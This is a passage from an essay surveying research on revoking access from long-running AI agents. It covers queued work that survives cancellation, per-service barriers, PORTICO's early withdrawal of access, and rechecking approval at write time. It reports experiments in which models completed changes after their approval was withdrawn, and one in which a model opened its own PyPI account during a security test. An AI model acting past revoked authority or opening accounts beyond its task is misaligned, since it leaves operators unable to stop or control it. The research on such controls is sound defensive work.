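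Even if the company cuts off every agent, it still needs some records, because it eventually has to restart them. Choi and colleagues consider two rules for restoring access. Under one, the system deletes the delegations of any agent that loses access, so A has to delegate again after the owner restores its access. Under the other, the old delegations stay on file and take effect again as soon as A regains access. The second rule gets the team back to work faster, but it also restores the misbehaving helper's access unless someone has found and removed A's delegation to it.

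## Experiments on work that continues after revocation

A rule like VERA's determines which agents keep their access, but it doesn't stop work that an agent has already handed off. An agent that works for days may have put a message in a queue, scheduled a task for the next morning, or used its first credential to obtain a second. It may also have made a reservation it hasn't confirmed or prepared a payment that needs only a final step. Any of these can take effect after the agent has lost its access.

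### What three signs of stopping leave open

An operator who shuts down an agent will usually look for three signs that it has stopped. Zhu and Wang's *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* explains how all three can appear while the work goes on:

| Sign | What it shows | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The service running the task acknowledges a cancellation | It received the request and may have tried to stop | Subtasks and prepared operations can finish |
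| The agent's process ends | One program has stopped | Jobs it left in queues or on schedules can run elsewhere |
| The issuer revokes the agent's token | That token no longer works, once any delay has passed | Credentials derived from it may work, and services may complete requests they have already accepted |

An acknowledged cancellation is weak evidence that work has stopped, because MCP and A2A, two protocols through which agents use tools and contact other agents, are designed to treat cancellation as a request. The service may already be past the point where it can stop.

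### A worker with two sponsors

In Zhu and Wang's main example, two sponsors, A and B, have separately authorised the same worker agent. The job for A has produced a queued message and a reservation at an outside service. The reservation might be for a rented server, and the message might be an instruction for the worker to confirm it.

A then withdraws. The controller receives an acknowledgement of its cancellation, revokes the token used to start the job and sees that the program that started the job has ended. But the message is still in the queue, and the worker is still running because B needs it. The worker picks up the message and confirms the reservation, so A has a server it tried to cancel.

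Shutting down the worker would also stop B's job, but leaving it running would let it keep using A's authority, because B still trusts it. Zhu and Wang propose a procedure that avoids both problems.

Each grant of authority belongs to a numbered period. To revoke A's authority, the system first moves A from period 1 to period 2 in a central record, after which nobody can issue or pass on new access under period 1. The system also makes a fixed list of the services where work for A could take effect and the messages already sent under A's authority. The queued message still carries authority from period 1, so this step alone doesn't disable it.

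Each service on the list then sets up a barrier, after which it refuses anything that depends on A's old authority. The services can't all do this at the same instant, so the worker's confirmation might reach the rental company after the central record has changed but before the company's barrier is up. The company goes by its own order of events, so if it accepted the confirmation before setting its barrier, A has rented the server, and the company must issue a receipt so that the rental doesn't go unnoticed.

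The system also has to account for messages in transit. The queue can be empty and the worker idle while a job is still on its way from one to the other. Each message therefore has its own identifier, and the system needs a record that the recipient accepted it, a barrier refused it or it expired. Comparing the totals sent and received would not be enough, because one lost message and one duplicate would leave them equal.

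Meanwhile the worker can carry on with B's jobs. If B's authority also covers the job A started, the system can move that job to B, but it has to make a new authorisation decision and record the change, and the job may not expand. If the job needed approval from both sponsors, the job has to stop.

### Stopped, not stopped or cannot tell

The procedure ends in one of three verdicts:

- *Stopped* means that every listed service has its barrier in place and that the system has accounted for every job and message that depended on A.
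- *Not stopped* means that the system knows of something still live, such as the message waiting in the queue.
- *Cannot tell* means that the system knows of nothing live but lacks some of the evidence. The rental company may not say whether it accepted the confirmation, for example.

If one service has a live job and another doesn't respond, the verdict is "not stopped", because one live job is enough to show that work is continuing. Waiting alone never changes a verdict of "cannot tell" to "stopped".

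This kind of uncertainty can arise even when no one is hiding anything. Zhou and Zhang point out that when a service's acknowledgement is lost, the sender can't tell whether its message was delivered, and resending it may repeat the operation.

Better monitoring elsewhere can't always resolve the uncertainty. If an outside service doesn't list its pending jobs and can't reject old ones, a job that has vanished looks the same from outside as one that will run tomorrow. Zhu and Wang prove that no method can use the remaining evidence to distinguish them reliably, so the only justified verdict is "cannot tell".

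Even "stopped" means only that A's old authority can't produce further changes at the listed services. The worker may still be working for B, and if the rental company accepted the confirmation before its barrier, somebody still has to cancel the server.

### What the 17 tests showed

Zhu and Wang built a working version of the procedure and ran it through 17 cases, each with a registered expected outcome. The most useful cases compare three ways of stopping the same job. In each, the worker had already scheduled its job when the controller acted. The worker acknowledged the cancellation, then submitted the change anyway.

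| What the controller did | Runs | What happened to the late change |
|---|---|---|
| Requested cancellation only | 2 | The service accepted it both times |
| Also retired the authority at its source | 1 | The service accepted it |
| Also set a barrier at the service | 2 | The service refused it both times |

Retiring the authority prevented new grants but did not stop a job that was already scheduled. The barrier also worked in two harder cases, when the system restarted after setting it and when a second program tried to act on a copy of the records it had loaded before the revocation.

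All 17 cases ended as registered. A separately written checking program produced the same results. It also rejected all 44 records that the researchers had deliberately altered, even though they had recalculated the checksums so that the changes could be detected only from the content.

These results show that the software follows its own rules. The order of events was fixed, so running each case many more times would probably have added little. The worker was a real program, but the services were local stand-ins and the changes were harmless entries in a file. The tests therefore can't show whether a commercial queue provider or payment company could set such a barrier, or would agree to account for every message.

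The guarantee also covers only registered services, which seems to me the more serious limit. Claude Mythos 5 opened its own account on PyPI during a security test. If an agent did that before its sponsor withdrew, nobody would have added the new account to the list of registered services. The system could return "stopped" while a job on that account was waiting to run.

### Ending access when a subtask ends

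An operator has less to track down at shutdown if agents don't keep access they no longer need. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a program that sits between a coding agent and its tools and withdraws temporary access as each part of a task ends.

In the paper's example, an agent is adding a timeout setting to one file and finds that it must also edit a second. PORTICO checks the request against rules written for the task, then gives the agent a temporary handle for the second file. The handle stops working when the tests pass. PORTICO runs those tests itself and ignores any claim by the agent that it has finished. The agent may remember the file's name, but it needs a new grant to open the file again.

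Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that granted the same access at the same times but never revoked it. Both completed the task in all ten runs. When the agent later tried to reread the file, PORTICO always refused and the other system always allowed it. PORTICO also blocked all six scripted attempts to write with an old handle, while the other system blocked none.

Withdrawing access early also stopped some legitimate work. Across 42 combinations of task and model on real code repositories, agents completed 31 with PORTICO and all 42 when access lasted for the whole task. In some cases the rules ended access too soon or offered no way to reopen it, and in others the agent didn't ask for it again. In a larger set of tests, agents completed 161 of 185 runs with PORTICO and 180 with a fixed list of permitted tools and files. Some of that difference came from access that PORTICO never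 granted, rather than from revocation.

Automatic withdrawal helps with access that nobody remembers to revoke. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examines eight production agents and finds that a user's consent can remain usable after the situation that justified it changes. The researchers confirmed this by reusing old consent on three agent systems. Matching consent more closely to each request reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

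PORTICO checks a handle when the agent makes a call. If access ends while a permitted call is under way, the call can still take effect unless a second check runs immediately before the change. The experiments avoided this problem by handling one request at a time.

### Checking again as the change takes effect

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) covers calls that are already under way when access is revoked. Suppose an agent has approval to publish software, but the owner withdraws it after the agent has prepared the release. A service that checks only the version of the files will still publish them, because the files haven't changed.

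The paper's remedy is for the service to confirm that a current approval covers the exact change, and to make that change, in one indivisible step. In the tests, services that checked first and wrote afterwards accepted every change whose approval the owner withdrew between the check and the write.

A single approval must also meet all of the service's conditions. Suppose a support ticket is now at version 8. An approval for version 7 is still in force, but the approval for version 8 has been revoked. If the service checks separately whether any approval is in force and whether any approval is for version 8, both checks will pass, even though nobody currently approves the change.

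In one experiment, agents fixed bugs and then published the corrected code. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each did this four times after the owner had silently withdrawn approval to publish to production. Without a check of the approval, all 12 releases went through. When the approval was checked, none went through, and in 11 of the 12 runs the agent instead published to a separately approved staging site, as its instructions allowed. In the other run, the agent stopped.

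An operator might hope to manage without the check by telling the agent that its approval has gone. Another experiment in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* tested this. The prompt allowed each model to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Midway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. The table gives the number of runs in which the model finished its task by making a change it was no longer authorised to make:

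| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

(Fable has fewer runs because its provider refused to answer the rest.)

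In the first column, the models had no way of discovering the change in 22 of the 36 cases, so that column isn't a fair measure of their obedience. The other columns measure it better. The three strongest models nearly always obeyed a notice, but a status tool helped only if the model used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the tool after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Sonnet did in 12.

A notice can also arrive too late. In 12 of its 15 failures, Qwen had sent the change along with its preparations, before any notice could reach it. In a separate test with LangChain, a framework for building agents, the approval lapsed after the model's last turn. The check stopped all 28 changes, every one of which went through without it.

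One gap remains when approvals and resources belong to different services. The approval service can issue a short-lived, single-use reservation, which the resource's service uses up as it makes the change. If the owner revokes the approval after the reservation is issued, the reservation still works until it expires. A shorter lifetime reduces this delay but causes more legitimate changes to fail. In tests on cloud machines with 16 simultaneous requests for different resources, about 96% of requests finished within 100 milliseconds and at least 99.69% within 300. The delay after revocation could therefore be a fraction of a second, compared with up to an hour for some of the tokens described earlier. But the machines were all in one cloud zone, and services further apart would probably need longer.

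The three designs act at different points:

| Design | What it withdraws or rechecks | When | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lingering Authority* | One temporary permission | When the subtask ends, and at each later call | A permitted call already under way |
| *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* | The approval for one change | As the service makes the change | Changes with an unexpired reservation, or that bypass the check |
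| *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* | Everything that depends on one sponsor's old authority | When the sponsor withdraws, then at each service's barrier | Changes at services missing from the list |

They can work together. Zhu and Wang suggest using the check from *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* to build the barrier at each service.

### An inventory or a crude cut

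A service with a barrier can refuse a request caused by a queued message, even if the message's location is unknown. In Zhu and Wang's tests, the barrier stopped the late change, while the inventory of jobs and messages allowed the system to report that nothing else was coming. An operator needs to know every service that can make a late change in order to prevent one, and also has to account for everything on its way to those services to prove that the work has stopped.

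The barrier also needs the rental company to record which sponsor's authority each request depends on. As with the helper that had access from two coordinators, a single entry for the worker can't separate A's job from B's.

If that information is missing or unreliable, the operator can have the company refuse everything from the worker, or from the whole team. This stops the message even if nobody knows it exists, though B loses some work. I think this is the better first step because waiting for a full inventory would give the agents more time, as it would have in the ARTEX intrusions. The inventory might also be inconclusive.

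But even a crude cutoff requires a list of the services the agent has used. Someone protecting a single database has only one place to block, while an operator whose agent has used services from 30 outside companies has to know all 30. The operator can't set barriers inside those companies' systems, so it can only close its accounts there or ask for help.

The cut also has to end eventually, and many queues keep messages through an outage and deliver them afterwards. If the operator lets the worker back in without clearing the queue, the worker will find A's message and confirm the reservation after all. The operator can prevent this by finding and deleting old jobs, or by keeping A's authority blocked after everything else reopens.

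Before a restart, the operator should also check the agents' memory. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five agent-memory systems a revoked policy along with its replacement. None enforced the revocation by default. The old policy could still come up when an agent searched its memory, rank above the new one and lead the agent to take an unsafe action.

A barrier may not catch work that continues under a revoked rule. Suppose a company cancels a rule that let its agent issue refunds without approval. The agent still needs access to the payment service to issue approved refunds, so the service will accept a refund made under the old rule unless it checks for approval itself. Shen and colleagues built a guard that withholds revoked records from the agent. Without something similar, an operator who restarts an agent with its old memory may also restore instructions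 the operator meant to cancel.
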